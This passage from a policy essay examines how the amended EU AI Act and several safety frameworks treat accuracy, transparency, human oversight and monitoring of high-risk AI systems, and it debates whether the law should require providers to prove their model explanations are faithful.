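The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* describes the protection as relocated rather than dropped, since the Commission must write equivalent requirements into machinery law. The paper also describes a similar arrangement for aviation, where new rules on AI safety components must take the Act's requirements into account.

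The amended Act excludes systems used only for purposes such as convenience or user assistance, but a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety. A manufacturer therefore can't avoid these rules by calling the excavator alarm a convenience feature.

The Act's performance requirements are broad. Article 15 calls for an appropriate level of accuracy, and *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the think tank CERRE, identified open questions about how to apply this. Harmonised standards should eventually provide answers, and systems that conform to them are presumed to comply with the law. But according to the European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed two deadlines, and the only standard published since the postponement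 concerns quality management.

The amended text on transparency in the European Commission's *Article 13* requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, how the provider measured it and what might change it. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to provide "information that is relevant to explain its output", but only "where applicable". The article therefore doesn't require a feature explanation for every decision.

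The European Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, requires that the people overseeing a system be able to interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware that they may rely on it too much. It mentions interpretation tools as something to take into account. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, heat maps didn't reliably protect clinicians from a biased model, which suggests that such tools won't achieve these aims by themselves.

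Providers will also have to monitor high-risk systems after sale. Under the amendment, the Commission will no longer set a compulsory template for the monitoring plan. It must instead publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

Two other changes matter for a hospital that buys a tumour detector. First, the exact duties for medical devices aren't settled, because the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where existing product laws already give equivalent protection, and it can then limit duties under the Act, including those in Articles 13 to 15. Second, a provider can keep selling a model of detector that was on the market before the duties apply, as long as its design stays the same. A significant design change brings in the full requirements. It could be important whether retraining counts as a significant change, because a retrained network may use different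 cues.

### Does anyone require a faithful explanation?

The next table separates what each framework asks for.

| Framework | Performance | Explanation | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 | Criteria set by the developer | No set form | Field monitoring |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Evidence for a safety argument | One possible supporting property | Measures during operation |
| UL 4600 | Safety case, no pass mark | Possible evidence in the safety case | Safety performance indicators |
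| AMLAS | Performance and robustness requirements | Only if linked to safety | Checks on assumptions in service |
| EASA concept paper | Assurance of data, training and model | Suited to the user, and valid | Recording and continuous assessment |
| FDA draft | Independent data, subgroups, often reader studies | Validation of explanation tools | Plan recommended, sometimes required |
| EU AI Act | Appropriate accuracy, stated to users | Where applicable | Plan required for high-risk systems |

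EASA and the FDA come closest to requiring proof of faithfulness, but both documents are guidance, and "valid" could mean several things. Neither Article 13 nor Article 14 of the AI Act explicitly requires such proof. A lawyer might argue that they require it indirectly, because Article 13 requires instructions to be correct and Article 14 requires that people be able to interpret the output correctly. Instructions that present an unfaithful heat map as the model's reasoning are arguably incorrect. But neither article specifies how to test faithfulness.

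### Should the law require proof?

One reason to require proof is that users can't check an explanation themselves. A content moderator who reads "flagged because the face boundary is blurred" can't access the model's activations or remove the blur latent to see whether the score changes, but the provider can. Without a requirement, providers also have a commercial reason to choose the explanation that users find most convincing, even if it is unfaithful.

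If a developer cites a camera's measurements in a safety case, an assessor will ask whether the camera is calibrated. The assessor should likewise ask whether an explanation cited as evidence has been tested for accuracy.

The main objection to requiring a test by law is that there is no agreed test. In Poolpol and colleagues' study of breast scans, a deletion test clearly separated Grad-CAM from a random ranking only with some ways of removing patches. If a law required a pass on "the deletion test" without specifying a version, providers could choose the one that suited them. Specifying a version might encourage them to design explanations that pass it, and could keep an outdated test in use for years.

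Proving that an explanation is faithful could also cost more than it is worth. A faithful explanation doesn't limit the number of misses, so a small company might improve safety more by spending the money on another 600 test cases. And if explanations are optional but expensive to prove faithful, providers may stop offering them, including to the engineers and investigators who could use them to find faults.

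These objections are convincing against requiring a provably faithful explanation for every detector, but much weaker against a rule that applies only when a provider relies on an explanation as evidence in a safety case or as a reason shown to users. The provider could avoid the requirement by not using explanations in these ways, and engineers could still use untested latents to look for hazards.

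Such a rule also wouldn't need a universal pass mark, since it could require the provider to publish what it tested, with which controls and on which images. Suppose a provider takes 200 portraits that its detector flagged with the explanation "boundary blur", sharpens the boundary in each and finds that the detector still flags 170. The moderator would then know that blur alone rarely decides the verdict, which wasn't clear from the original explanation. The detector may still use blur, because other cues may be enough to keep those portraits flagged.
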